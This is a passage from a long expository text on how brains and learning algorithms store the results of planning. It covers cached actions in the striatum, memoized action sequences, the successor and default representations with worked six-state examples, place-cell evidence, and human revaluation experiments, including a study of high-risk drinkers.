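Greenstreet and colleagues found the same in a simulation of the task, with one system that learned from reward and one that learned from repetition. The reward system had an actor and a critic, and both used the reward prediction error $\delta_{\text{RPE}}=r-V$. The repetition system, which stood for the tail, used the action prediction error $\delta_{\text{APE}}=a-p_a$, where $p_a$ is how strongly it predicted the action taken. For the sound heard and the action taken, the updates were

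$$W_{\text{actor}}\leftarrow W_{\text{actor}}+0.04\,\delta_{\text{RPE}},\qquad W_{\text{tail}}\leftarrow W_{\text{tail}}+0.02\,\delta_{\text{APE}}$$

The simulated mouse learned the task fastest with both the repetition and reward systems. It also learned with the reward system alone, but never with the repetition system alone. At first the combined system learned no faster than the reward system, because there was no consistent choice to repeat. Once the reward system began to favor the right port, repetition strengthened the preference.

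The simulation also let the actor's weights fade over time, so control passed from the actor to the tail, while the critic kept its estimate of the reward to expect after each sound. The simulated expert therefore stored both actions and values, but its choices came from the stored actions. The handover depends on this fading, which the researchers assumed on the basis of earlier work on the striatum. They also found some support for the handover in mice. In eight animals, silencing neurons in the tail had little effect early in training and began to change choices consistently only once the mice were correct on more than 65% of trials.

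The teacher in this simulation, an actor and critic, learns from reward without a model of the task and does not plan. The task also requires little planning, since each trial involves one sound, one choice and one possible drop of water. The experiments are therefore evidence that the brain can copy choices from one learning system into another that ignores value, but not that it copies the results of search.

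The repetition rule uses only the state, the action and the strength of the prediction, so it does not depend on how the brain chose the action. If a planner had chosen the turns, the tail of the striatum would presumably have learned them in the same way. The connection to habits that survive devaluation is also an inference, because Greenstreet and colleagues varied how much water the mice received but did not make the water unattractive.

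They also suggest that such a store might be useful because its action tendencies reflect long-term value without encoding it, since the actions an animal repeats are usually ones it first took in pursuit of reward. The tendencies are also stable. In the corresponding part of the primate brain, learned associations between stimuli and actions have lasted more than 100 days without reinforcement.

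### Reusing planned sequences of actions

A different kind of experiment provides evidence that people store the results of planning. In *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015) placed people in one of six states and asked them to plan three to five moves to earn as many points as possible. Most moves brought small gains or losses, but three lost 70 points and one, from state 1 to state 2, earned 140.

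Huys and colleagues did not tell participants how to plan. They fitted models to participants' choices and found three shortcuts. Participants often stopped considering a path once it included a large loss. They divided long problems into shorter ones, which usually ended with the move that earned 140 points. They also used memoization, which means reusing a remembered path instead of planning again. According to Huys and colleagues, each person came to favor particular sequences of actions for reaching a subgoal.

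*How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time* (Daniel, Schuck and Niv, 2015) describes a five-move problem that starts in state 5. The best path, 5-1-2-5-1-2, collects the large reward of 140 points twice but loses 210 points on the other three moves, for a total of 70. Participants most often took a path that earned 60 points, the second-best total. Its first section, up to the large reward, earned more than the first section of the best path, so it looked better to someone planning one section at a time.

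Huys and colleagues compare memoization to travel on the London Underground. A person who works near Tottenham Court Road already knows how to get there and can reuse that route as part of a journey to the cinema. People's early experiences influence which routes they reuse, and Huys and colleagues found such differences in reuse between participants.

A stored sequence is a type of cached policy that covers several moves at once. It preserves the plan that the ChessBench networks lost when they stored only the value of a won position. But a person who runs through a sequence without checking each state will continue even if the first move has led somewhere unexpected.

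Of the findings on people and animals here, memoization is the closest to distilling a search, because participants had to plan to solve the problems. But the evidence for it comes from models fitted to people's choices, and the experiment did not test what people do with a remembered sequence when its rewards or routes change. Participants also combined memory with partial searches and with simple moves that looked good in the short term.

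Rats may form sequences too. *Learning the structure of the world* studied rats that had to press left then right, or right then left, to earn a reward. With training, the rats paused less between the two presses, which fits the idea that they had joined them into a single action. But they might also have learned more about the structure of the task, which could change their first choices in much the same way as forming sequences would.

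Stored action sequences weaken some of the evidence that people store values. Much of that evidence comes from two-step tasks, in which each first choice usually, but not always, leads to the same second situation. If a reward follows an unusual transition, a person who plans should be more inclined to change the first choice, because the other option leads to that situation more often. Someone who acts from stored values should repeat the first choice, because a reward followed it. Someone who has stored the two actions as a unit, and repeats the unit after a reward, should also repeat the first choice. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) accepts that this second explanation fits the results of the original two-step task and that people do use action sequences, but it disputes the claim that sequences account for all the apparent evidence of stored values.

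Defenders of stored values also point to similarities between the two theories. An editorial, *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (2021), notes that in both classic habit theory and learning from cached values, people respond according to past rewards rather than current goals, and have to act in order to learn. Greenstreet and colleagues' results are also compatible with a role for stored values. The reward signal in the ventral striatum behaved as the stored-value theory predicts, and in their simulation, repetition helped only after values had been learned.

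## Storing a predictive map: the successor representation

A predictive map stores only which states will follow, information that stored values and actions don't contain. The agent therefore keeps the rewards in a separate list and combines them with the map when it has to choose.

Dayan (1993) introduced and named the successor representation as a way to help a learner generalize, in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. Dayan argued that what a learner knows about one state should carry over to another if similar states follow both. Two squares on either side of a wall are close on a floor plan, but a learner that has to walk around the wall should treat them as far apart.

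### From values to visits

The value of a state is the expected sum of the discounted rewards that follow it:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_{t+1})\,\middle|\,s_0=s\right]$$

The sum runs over time steps. But the reward depends only on the state in which the agent arrives, so one can sort the terms by state instead. For each state $j$, one counts how often the agent will arrive there, gives later arrivals less weight, and multiplies the total by $R(j)$. These weighted counts form the successor representation $M$:

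$$M^{\pi}(s,j)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{1}[s_{t+1}=j]\,\middle|\,s_0=s\right],\qquad V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{j}M^{\pi}(s,j)\,R(j)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Carvalho and colleagues use this form. Russek and colleagues also count the agent's current state, which changes the entries but not the argument.

The map takes more storage than a list of state values. With 1,000 states, the map has a million entries and the list has 1,000. But the agent can work out the value of any state from one row of the map and the list of rewards, without simulating anything.

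$M$ obeys its own version of the Bellman equation, with arrivals in place of rewards:

$$M^{\pi}(s,j)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\left[\mathbb{1}[s'=j]+\gamma M^{\pi}(s',j)\right]$$

An agent with a model of the world can solve this equation directly. Let $T^{\pi}$ be the matrix of one-step transition probabilities when the agent follows $\pi$. Then

$$M^{\pi}=T^{\pi}+\gamma (T^{\pi})^2+\gamma^2 (T^{\pi})^3+\dots=T^{\pi}(I-\gamma T^{\pi})^{-1}$$

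where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term covers the states one step away, the next term those two steps away, and so on. Carvalho and colleagues therefore describe the map as a compiled version of the transition model.

### An error about states

An agent without a model can learn the map from experience. After each move from $s$ to $s'$, it updates the whole row for $s$, one entry for every state $j$:

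$$M(s,j)\leftarrow M(s,j)+\eta\left[\mathbb{1}[s'=j]+\gamma M(s',j)-M(s,j)\right]$$

The term in brackets is a prediction error about states and contains no reward. It is positive for states that the agent reaches, or now expects to reach, more than the old row predicted, and negative for those it reaches or expects to reach less.

In the six-state world, suppose the map starts empty, $\gamma$ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. On the first trip from state 1 through state 3 to state 5, the entries $M(1,3)$ and $M(3,5)$ rise to 0.1. $M(1,5)$ stays at 0 because the row for state 3 was still empty when the learner left state 1. On the second trip, $M(1,5)$ rises to 0.01. Predictions about distant states thus spread backwards along the route over repeated trips, as cached values do.

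Multiplying the map's error for each state by that state's reward and summing the results gives exactly the reward prediction error, $R(s')+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$. An agent that knows the rewards will therefore reach the same values at the same speed whether it learns the map or learns the values directly, unless a reward changes.

### The six-state world with a map

After enough practice, the learner's map contains these rows. The learner can reach state 7 from state 4 but has learned to avoid it because it gives no reward.

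| From | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | State 6 | State 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| State 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the reward is 10 in state 5 and 1 in state 6, the row for state 1 gives a value of 10 and the row for state 2 gives a value of 1.

After reward revaluation, the learner changes two entries in its list of rewards. The row for state 1 still predicts state 5, where the reward is now 1, so state 1 has a value of 1 and state 2 has a value of 10. The learner chooses state 2 on its first attempt.

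After transition revaluation, practice from states 3 and 4 corrects their rows, but the rows for states 1 and 2 do not change. The map still predicts that state 1 leads to state 5, so the learner still values state 1 at 10 and picks the wrong start. Because the rewards have not changed, the repair is as slow as it was for cached values.

Policy revaluation also defeats the map, although nothing about the routes has changed. The row for state 2 still assumes the old choice at state 4, so it predicts a visit to state 6 and none to state 7, which now pays 20:

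$$V(2)=M(2,6)\times 1+M(2,7)\times 20=1\times 1+0\times 20=1$$

The learner stays with state 1, which is worth 10, and misses the 20.

| Situation | State 1's row predicts | State 2's row predicts | Rewards of states 5, 6, 7 | $V(1)$ | $V(2)$ | Start chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original world | 3, 5 | 4, 6 | 10, 1, 0 | 10 | 1 | State 1, correct |
| Reward revaluation | 3, 5 | 4, 6 | 1, 10, 0 | 1 | 10 | State 2, correct |
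| Transition revaluation | 3, 5 | 4, 6 | 10, 1, 0 | 10 | 1 | State 1, wrong |
| Policy revaluation | 3, 5 | 4, 6 | 10, 1, 20 | 10 | 1 | State 1, wrong |

How badly the map fails in the last case depends on the learner's choices during training. If it had gone to state 7 on a tenth of its visits to state 4, $M(2,7)$ would be 0.1 and the value of state 2 would be $0.9\times 1+0.1\times 20=2.9$, still far below 10. To choose correctly at the start, it would need to have gone to state 7 on more than 47% of those visits. A learner that chose at random would choose correctly, because its value for state 2 would be 10.5. But if state 4 had a third exit, leading to a worthless state, that value would fall to 7 and the random learner would also fail.

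### Training the map by planning or replay

Russek and colleagues compared three ways of training the map, using their grid versions of Tolman's mazes and a similar maze for policy revaluation.

SR-TD, the version that learns from experience alone, first learned the map for random movement. In the latent-learning test, it then immediately took the shortest path to the new reward. An agent with cached values and one step of look-ahead could not do this, because it had learned nothing about the routes. In the detour test, SR-TD corrected only the map's row for the square next to the barrier and, when returned to the start, still headed straight for the barrier.

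SR-MB stores one-step transitions and recomputes the map before each decision. In the six-state world, once it has recorded that state 3 leads to state 6, its new row for state 1 predicts a visit to state 6, and it chooses correctly. It therefore passes reward and transition revaluation. It fails policy revaluation because $T^{\pi}$ combines where each exit leads with how often the agent used to take it, so the new map still reflects the old habit of leaving state 4 for state 6. If the agent had made the choice at state 4 often enough since the change to record its new preference, recomputing the map would give the right answer.

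An ordinary planner avoids this by taking the best action at every state. Doing that while building the map requires knowing the rewards. Russek and colleagues assume that the brain predicts states in the cortex or hippocampus and brings in rewards only afterwards, in the striatum, so SR-MB has to build the map without them. The failure therefore follows from an assumption about anatomy, and a machine with a model and a list of rewards could use the rewards while building the map.

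SR-Dyna updates the map between decisions by replaying remembered transitions. The map has a row for each pair of state and action. When SR-Dyna replays a move, it assumes the agent will next take the action that looks best under the current rewards, not the one it took at the time. Suppose the six-state learner has found the reward of 20 and has a correct row for the exit to state 7. When it replays the step from state 2 to state 4, it picks that exit as the best next action and moves the row for that step a tenth of the way towards the exit's row. Seven such replays raise the value of state 2 above 10 without any further travel.

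Russek and colleagues gave the agent 10,000 replayed samples in their maze version of policy revaluation, and it passed all three tests. With too few samples it performed only as well as SR-TD, which passes only reward revaluation. They compared it with Dyna-Q, an older method that uses replay to update action values instead of a map, and which also passed all three tests with enough replay but failed all three with too little. A predictive map therefore needs no replay to cope with new rewards, and replay extends it to new routes and new choices. An experimenter could in principle tell these methods apart by shortening people's rest periods or filling them with a distracting task.

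SR-Dyna comes closest to distilling a search. It works out consequences offline with stored knowledge of the world and trains a fast system on the result, as AlphaZero does with its policy head. But SR-Dyna stores predictions about where good choices lead. These predictions assume the choices that were best when the agent last replayed its experience, so a further change in reward can make them wrong again.

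### The default representation

*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (Piray and Daw, 2021) addresses the successor representation's dependence on old choices without using replay. The best action now depends on the best action at the next step, which depends on the one after that. The successor representation avoids this problem by assuming that later choices are fixed. Piray and Daw instead adapted Emanuel Todorov's method from control engineering, which changes the problem slightly so that it has a simple exact solution.

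The agent has a default policy $\pi^d$, such as choosing each exit equally often. It may depart from the default, but it pays a cost equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its policy and the default. With this cost included, the optimal values satisfy a linear equation:

$$\exp(\mathbf{v}^{*})=\mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{P}\,\exp(\mathbf{r})$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ contains the rewards of the final states, and $\mathbf{P}$ gives the probability of stepping from each earlier state into each final one. The matrix $\mathbf{M}$ is the default representation, which measures how close the earlier states are to one another under the default policy and closely resembles a successor representation. If the earlier states carry no costs, $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{P}$ is the probability of ending in each final state under the default policy.

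What differs is how the agent averages the rewards. In policy revaluation with an even default, both methods predict a 50% chance of reaching state 6 and a 50% chance of reaching state 7. The successor representation takes the ordinary average of 1 and 20, which is 10.5. The default representation averages the exponentials and then takes the logarithm:

$$v^{*}(2)=\ln\left(\tfrac12 e^{1}+\tfrac12 e^{20}\right)\approx 19.3$$

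The largest reward dominates an average of exponentials, so the result is close to the maximum that a full search would find. With the third, worthless exit, the value is 18.9 instead of 7. If the default is the old policy with a little exploration, so that state 7 has a probability of only 2%, the value of state 2 is 16.1 and the learner still picks the correct start. If the default gave state 7 zero probability, the value would be 1 and the method would fail.

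Piray and Daw tested the method on a seven-level decision tree with two branches at every point and random costs between 0 and 10. Over 100 simulations, its average cost was close to the lowest possible. In a 10-by-10 maze, one stored map gave the shortest path between every pair of squares.

When routes change, the agent still needs a new map, but it can compute the correction from the old map with a small matrix operation, whose size depends on the number of states whose exits have changed. A successor representation can be corrected in the same way, but the corrected map would still assume the agent's old choices, and a blocked path usually requires different ones.

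The method's drawback is that it biases choices towards the default, more strongly when the rewards are smaller. If all the rewards in the example are divided by ten, state 1 leads to 1, state 6 gives 0.1 and state 7 gives 2. With the even default, state 2 is now worth 1.45, but the learner starts there only 61% of the time. With the 2% default, state 2 is worth 0.21, and the learner wrongly prefers state 1. Piray and Daw regard such errors as a strength of the model, since people and animals also lapse partially and occasionally into old responses, rather than showing only all-or-nothing habits.

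The method also assumes that the agent can decide where each step leads. Piray and Daw give an example of a state from which either action leads to a gain of 10 or a loss of 10 with equal chance, so the state is worth 0 on average. The method values it at about 9.3, as if the agent could choose the gain, and ranks it above a state with a higher expected value.

| Method | Rewards change | Routes change | A later choice should change |
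|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| SR-TD, map learned from experience | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| SR-MB, map recomputed at each decision | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| SR-Dyna, little replay | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| SR-Dyna, enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Default representation | Passes | Passes after a correction to the map | Passes, with a bias towards the default |

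### What exploration leaves in the map

Because the map stores where the learner tends to go, even unrewarded behavior affects what the learner can do later. In studies of latent learning, exploring a maze without reward usually helps animals later, but how much it helps depends on how the experimenter arranges the exploration. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) used the map's dependence on behavior to explain this variation in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*.

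Karn and Munn let rats explore a maze on five days. Some stayed in the maze each day until they reached the place where food would later appear. Others explored for the same length of time but were taken out wherever they were. Both groups later learned faster than rats with no exploration, and the group that had always finished at the future food site learned fastest. Sutherland and Linggard's water maze study also included rats that had first learned about a platform in the wrong place. These rats were slower than newcomers at first but soon overtook them.

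Menezes and colleagues simulated these designs with a neural network that learned a successor representation. The agents had 50 trials without reward, then 50 with a reward at the goal. Agents whose exploration had ended at the future goal learned faster than agents that had explored without a target, explored towards the wrong place or not explored at all. The six-state world shows why this should happen. A learner that went from state 4 to state 7 on 90% of its early visits values state 2 at 18.1 as soon as it finds the reward of 20 in state 7, while one that did so on 10% of visits values it at 2.9.

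In the designs where exploration ended at a particular place, the researchers added replays of the agent staying there, to imitate the time that rats spent confined in the goal box. These replays strengthen the final place in the map, which favors the result above. They are reasonable as a model of the experiments, but they make it harder to tell how much of the advantage came from the routes alone.

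A learned policy can also take a predictive map as input. Tsurumi and Morita (2025), in *A neural network model combining the successor representation and actor-critic methods*, gave simulated agents a map learned from random exploration and then held it fixed. In an open grid, the agents learned to reach the goal faster when the actor used the map, while giving it to the critic made less difference. Such an agent still stores action preferences and has to relearn them when the goal moves, but with the map, what it learns in one state generalizes to other states that lead to similar places.

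### Dopamine errors without reward

If the brain learns such a map by the rule above, it should have a signal for errors in predicting states that have no value. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, looked for this signal in dopamine. Rats experienced pairs of neutral cues, A followed by B and C followed by D, without any food. The researchers measured dopamine in 14 rats in two parts of the striatum, the nucleus accumbens and the dorsomedial striatum.

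At first, every cue produced a similar burst of dopamine. With repetition all the bursts shrank, as expected when cues lose their novelty, but those to B and D, which other cues predicted, shrank faster and further. To separate prediction from familiarity, the researchers reversed the order of the pairs for five other rats. The response in the accumbens to B and D, which no other cue now predicted, returned at once, and the response to A and C fell slightly. For six more rats they swapped the partners, so that D followed A and B followed C. The second cue in each pair was still familiar and still followed another cue, but not its usual one, and the dopamine response to it rose again, more slowly than in the other tests.

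When B was later followed by food, dopamine in the accumbens also behaved as a reward prediction error. The same signal therefore seems to carry errors about both states and rewards. Russek and colleagues had not expected this, because in their model dopamine trains only the reward part of the system, and connections between neurons that fire in succession learn the map.

Costa and colleagues say that models with something like a successor representation explain their results better than purely reward-based models. However, the results do not distinguish a map of distant states from knowledge of one-step transitions. Learning one-step transitions also requires prediction errors about states, and with pairs of cues both kinds of learning predict much the same signal. The recordings also give only one overall dopamine level at each site, whereas the learning rule for the successor representation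 needs a separate error for every state.

The experiment's final test was a kind of reward revaluation. Cue A had never come with food, but it had led to B, and B now did. Six control rats visited the food port more during A than during C, so they had combined the two associations. A predictive map would allow this if the food is treated as a reward that the rat collects in state B. But dopamine in these rats responded equally to A and C. The researchers had expected a larger response to A because earlier recordings had found that dopamine neurons fire more to it. They suggest that dopamine release may not always follow the neurons' firing. It therefore remains uncertain how a learned map leads to a dopamine signal for value.

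### Place cells as a predictive map

The best-known proposal is that the brain stores such a map in the hippocampus. Many hippocampal neurons are place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. In 2017 Kimberly Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that these cells form a successor representation. On this view, each cell encodes how much the animal can expect to occupy that cell's location in the near future (George, de Cothi and colleagues, 2023, *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession*).

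*Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* (Bono, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with an animal that always runs from left to right along a track divided into four sections. A cell for the last section corresponds to the last column of the map. If the map counts the current state and $\gamma$ is 0.8, the cell fires at full strength in section 4, at 80% in section 3, at 64% in section 2 and at 51% in section 1. Its field therefore stretches backwards along the route. If the animal usually ran the other way, the cell would fire only in section 4. Bono and colleagues cite evidence that place fields change with how an animal moves through an environment and with changes to the environment itself.

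Bono and colleagues also showed how the hippocampus could learn the map without a separate error signal like the one dopamine carries for reward. Their model has two layers of spiking neurons, representing the hippocampal regions CA3 and CA1. A connection grows stronger when a CA3 neuron fires just before a CA1 neuron, and otherwise tends to weaken. They proved that the connections converge to the successor representation. When the simulated animal moves at normal speed, the model learns step by step, as in the rule above. During rapid replay of a route, it learns from whole journeys at a time. The proof establishes that a plausible circuit could learn the map, but not that the hippocampus does.

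### Locked doors and stable grids

A map of future visits should change when a route closes. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, tested this with five rats in four identical boxes arranged in a square. The rats pushed through doors between the boxes, which the researchers could lock in one or both directions. Locked and unlocked doors looked the same to the rats, so locking a door changed the routes but not the shape of the space. Earlier experiments had often inserted a barrier, which changes both.

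The rats learned quickly, pushing less on locked doors than on open ones within the first quarter of a session, but their CA1 place cells showed no matching change. The researchers recorded 261 place cells in sessions with one door locked both ways and 161 in sessions with every door locked one way. The cells' firing patterns changed no more when doors were locked than between two sessions with all doors open, even within 25 centimeters of a locked door. Most place fields did not extend through the doors, including the open ones, although a map of likely next locations might be expected to extend through a door the animal uses.

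This is strong evidence against the idea that these cells encode connections between places in a simple way, since the rats' behavior shows that some part of the brain had the information. It is weaker evidence against predictive maps in general. The main analysis used periods when the rats were foraging inside the boxes, and Duvelle and colleagues note that the successor representation may describe place cells better when animals repeat the same routes. They also note that the connections may be stored in other regions, such as CA3, the subiculum or the entorhinal cortex, or in the order in which place cells fire together during replay.

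Piray and Daw raise a different objection, based on grid cells. These neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a major source of input to the hippocampus, fire at regularly spaced points across an area. One theory holds that their patterns are a compressed form of the successor representation, in which case they should change whenever the animal's habits change. In experiments by Derdikman and colleagues, the grid patterns changed when walls formed a hairpin maze, but not when rats were trained to run the same hairpin route in an open space. Piray and Daw argue that the default representation fits this result better, because its default policy can stay the same while behavior changes. But a plain map of the layout, with no predictions in it, would also be unaffected by the rats' habits, so the result is stronger evidence against a map tied to current behavior than for the default representation.

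Recent models apply the predictive idea to other cells. *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping* (2026) applies it to the subiculum, a neighboring region that receives input from CA1. The model's simulated neurons predict upcoming place-cell activity, and many of them respond to boundaries. These responses stay largely stable when the place cells change moderately, and they appear on both sides of a newly inserted barrier, as in recordings from animals. Inserting a barrier changes both the shape of the space and the routes through it, so these recordings cannot show whether the subiculum would respond to a locked door, which changes only the routes.

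## Human tests with changed rewards, routes and choices

Recordings from rats leave it uncertain whether the hippocampus stores a predictive map. The main evidence that people use such a map to make choices comes from two experiments that Momennejad and colleagues published in 2017, which measured how people's choices shifted after the task changed.

### Watching sequences of pictures

In the first experiment, 58 people each played 20 games based on the six-state world. Each state was a picture of a face, a scene or an object. Participants made no moves. They watched the pictures and sorted each one into its category to keep their attention on the screen. The researchers had recruited 69 people but excluded four who did not learn the task in time and seven who sorted fewer than 80% of the pictures correctly.

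In the learning phase, participants saw both three-picture sequences and the rewards at the end. After every five pictures they said which of the two middle pictures they preferred, and the phase ended when they had chosen the better one three times or had seen 20 pictures. They then rated, on a continuous scale, which starting picture led to more reward. In the relearning phase, every sequence began with a middle picture. Participants then rated the starting pictures again. Eight games tested reward revaluation, eight tested transition revaluation, and nothing changed in the other four.

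The revaluation score is the difference between the two ratings, and it is positive if the rating moved toward the start that was now better. In games without a change, the average score was not reliably different from zero, so forgetting and careless answers do not explain the other results. Scores were far above this level after both kinds of change, and higher after reward changes than after route changes.

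The gap between the reward-change and route-change conditions was reliable but modest. The average difference between them, divided by how much that difference varied from person to person, was 0.38, compared with 1.19 for route changes versus no change. Participants improved with practice by about the same amount in both conditions. They took longest to answer after route changes, which may mean that they were working something out.

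### Choosing rooms in a castle

The gap could also arise if people always plan but learn new payments faster than new routes. Momennejad and colleagues tested this by adding policy revaluation to their second experiment. If the explanation is right, people should do as well after policy revaluation as after reward revaluation.

The researchers recruited 115 people online and excluded 27 who had not learned the right choices in every game, which left 88. Participants moved a character through a castle. The first room led to two middle rooms, each with two open exits to rooms with rewards. Participants completed 39 training trials and then nine relearning trials, none of which began in the first room. The test was a single choice in the first room, scored 1 if they switched to the other middle room and 0 otherwise.

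Each participant played four games, one for each condition:

- Reward revaluation: a reward that participants were used to collecting through the less profitable middle room became the largest in the castle.
- Transition revaluation: the open exits changed, so that only the other middle room now led to the largest reward.
- Policy revaluation: the room with the smallest reward, which participants had learned to avoid, now had the largest.
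- Control: the largest reward grew, so the best choice stayed the same.

The odds that a participant switched were 2.2 times as high after reward revaluation as after transition revaluation, and 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. With an odds ratio of 2.2, if half of a group switched after transition revaluation, 69% would switch after reward revaluation. Switching did not differ reliably between transition and policy revaluation, but participants switched much more often in both than in the control game, where the odds were about a tenth as high.

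Participants had as much trouble adjusting to a new payment as to a new route when the payment called for a different choice at a later step. A learner that relies on a predictive map based on its old choices would have this trouble with payments, but a planner that learns routes slowly would not.

### What each kind of storage predicts

In the six-state world, the learner at first values state 1 at 10 and state 2 at 1, a gap of 9 points. The table shows how far each change moves each learner's comparison toward state 2. In the mixtures, $w$ is the weight on planning, $m$ is the weight on the map, and any remaining weight is on stored values.

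| What the learner uses | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation | Policy revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stored values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictive map | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Full planning | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| Planning and stored values | $18w$ | $18w$ | $19w$ |
| Planning and a map | 18 | $18w$ | $19w$ |
| Planning, a map and stored values | $18(w+m)$ | $18w$ | $19w$ |

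People adjusted after every change, so they were not relying only on stored actions, stored values or a predictive map. They adjusted less after changes to routes and later choices than after changes to rewards, which rules out planning alone and any mixture of only planning and stored values. The two mixtures that combine planning with a predictive map fit the order of the results. Momennejad and colleagues used the one without stored values, but they suggest that stored values may explain why people did not adjust fully even after reward changes.

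The researchers compared this mixture with planning alone and with a map alone, and only the mixture reproduced the pattern. This is a weak test, because they fitted two free parameters to only three average scores in the first experiment and four in the second. The ranking of the conditions is stronger evidence than the quality of the fit.

Like outcome devaluation, these experiments cannot separate stored actions from stored values, so behavior that researchers attribute to "model-free" learning could equally come from a tendency to repeat an action.

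### Why people partly succeed with new routes

Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the brain uses the predictive map by default and switches to planning when the map is likely to be wrong. The slow answers after route changes fit this. But they point out that recognizing perfectly when to plan could be as hard as planning itself. Offline replay between the phases, as in SR-Dyna, would produce the same partial success without planning at the moment of choice.

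A better map might also be enough. The Kalman filter is a standard engineering method that makes larger corrections to less certain estimates. A learner that applies it to the successor representation stores the map, its uncertainty about each entry, and how strongly the entries vary together. Each trip from state 1 through state 3 teaches it that $M(1,5)$ and $M(3,5)$ should match. When it later finds that state 3 no longer leads to state 5, it lowers $M(3,5)$ and, because the two entries are tied, also lowers $M(1,5)$ without having to go back to state 1.

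Suppose that each entry starts at 0 with a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 0.1, $\gamma$ is 1, and the learner assumes that the world does not change. After ten trips along each route, any correction to $M(3,5)$ also changes $M(1,5)$ by 99% as much. The corrections are small, because ten consistent trips have left the learner with little uncertainty. After five relearning trips from each middle state, the learner has partly adjusted, as people did, and still prefers state 1, but by 2.9 points instead of 8.7.

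The castle experiment is a problem for this explanation. In the policy condition, all nine relearning trials began in the rooms with the rewards, so participants never left a middle room and saw no transitions that could update a map. A Kalman learner would therefore have kept its old predictions and switched only if it had often visited the neglected room during training. Participants switched far more often than in the control game, so planning or replay probably contributed.

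In *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024) explain the first experiment through memory for single events. Their neural network stores every moment as a separate record of the stimulus, the context and the outcome. The context is a running blend of recent stimuli and of contexts retrieved from memory. When a stimulus appears, the network compares it and the current context with every stored record and averages their outcomes, giving more weight to closer matches.

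Old and new records therefore compete. After either kind of revaluation, the old records connect state 1 to a reward of 10 and the new ones imply a reward of 1. If the new records get 60% of the weight, state 1 is worth 4.6 and state 2 is worth 6.4, so the learner switches but with a much weaker preference than a planner would have. Competition alone would weaken the preference after both kinds of change, so any difference in performance between them has to come from how closely the context at the test matches each record, which sets the record's weight. Giallanza and colleagues report that their simulations account for the human results. If so, people could do better with new rewards than with new routes without having stored long-run predictions.

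### Drinkers in a bar and an apartment

*The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) extended the castle task to study addiction. One theory holds that drinking begins as a goal-directed choice and becomes a habit, but the evidence from people is mixed. The researchers suspected that standard tests miss a subtler kind of habit, in which a person acts on an outdated predictive map. Someone who often goes from work to a bar might keep predicting the bar whenever they leave the office.

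An online study tested 520 people, half with high-risk and half with low-risk drinking according to a standard questionnaire. Based on their answers to a second questionnaire, 228 of the 260 high-risk drinkers and 48 of the 260 low-risk drinkers met the criteria for alcohol use disorder. Half of each group collected glasses of their favorite drink in a virtual bar, and the other half collected hidden cash in a virtual apartment.

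The task had ten states in five stages, and participants made two choices to select one of four paths. They made 24 learning trips from the start, following each path once in the first four. They then made nine relearning trips that began at the third stage. Finally, they chose a path from the start five times, without learning whether they had chosen well.

In addition to the conditions of the castle experiment, Musial and colleagues included one they call goal-state revaluation. A large reward appears in a previously unrewarded state that participants used to pass through on the way to a small reward. This condition was meant to reveal a rigid, reduced map, which no longer updates and predicts visits only to previously rewarded states. A person who relied on such a map would often miss the new reward, because the map has no entry for that state.

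The researchers predicted in their preregistration that high-risk drinkers would rely more on a predictive map, especially in the bar. But the gap in performance between reward and route changes was no larger in high-risk drinkers than in low-risk drinkers in either setting. People also coped as well with goal-state revaluation as with ordinary reward revaluation, so there was no sign of the reduced map the researchers had predicted.

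The setting did make a difference in both groups. In the apartment, the odds of switching were 73 times as high after reward changes as after route changes, compared with only 9 times in the bar. In the model that fitted best, the weight on the map fell from 0.69 in the apartment to 0.63 in the bar, and the weight on stored values rose. The researchers argue that low motivation is an unlikely explanation, because people learned the best paths equally well in both settings. But the settings differed in more than their associations with alcohol. People played for drinks in the bar and cash in the apartment, and the participants in the two settings also differed in country of residence.

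### A map that ignores old choices

The new results partly contradict those from 2017. The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment, who most closely matched the earlier participants, adjusted well to new rewards and equally well in policy revaluation, where a standard predictive map should fail. But after route changes, they switched no more often than when nothing relevant had changed. Across all 520 participants, some people did adjust to new routes, but policy revaluation was again about as easy as reward revaluation.

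This brings back the explanation that the castle experiment had excluded. If policy revaluation is as easy as reward revaluation, people may be planners who learn rewards faster than transitions between states. Musial and colleagues simulated such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions, and it produced the main features of the human pattern.

Simulated learners that used a standard predictive map often failed to find the best path in the learning phase, whereas fewer than 6% of people in each condition failed. Early exploration does not explain people's success in policy revaluation. Low-risk drinkers had taken the neglected path in the apartment on only about 1% of learning trips, and those who took it more often were no better at adjusting.

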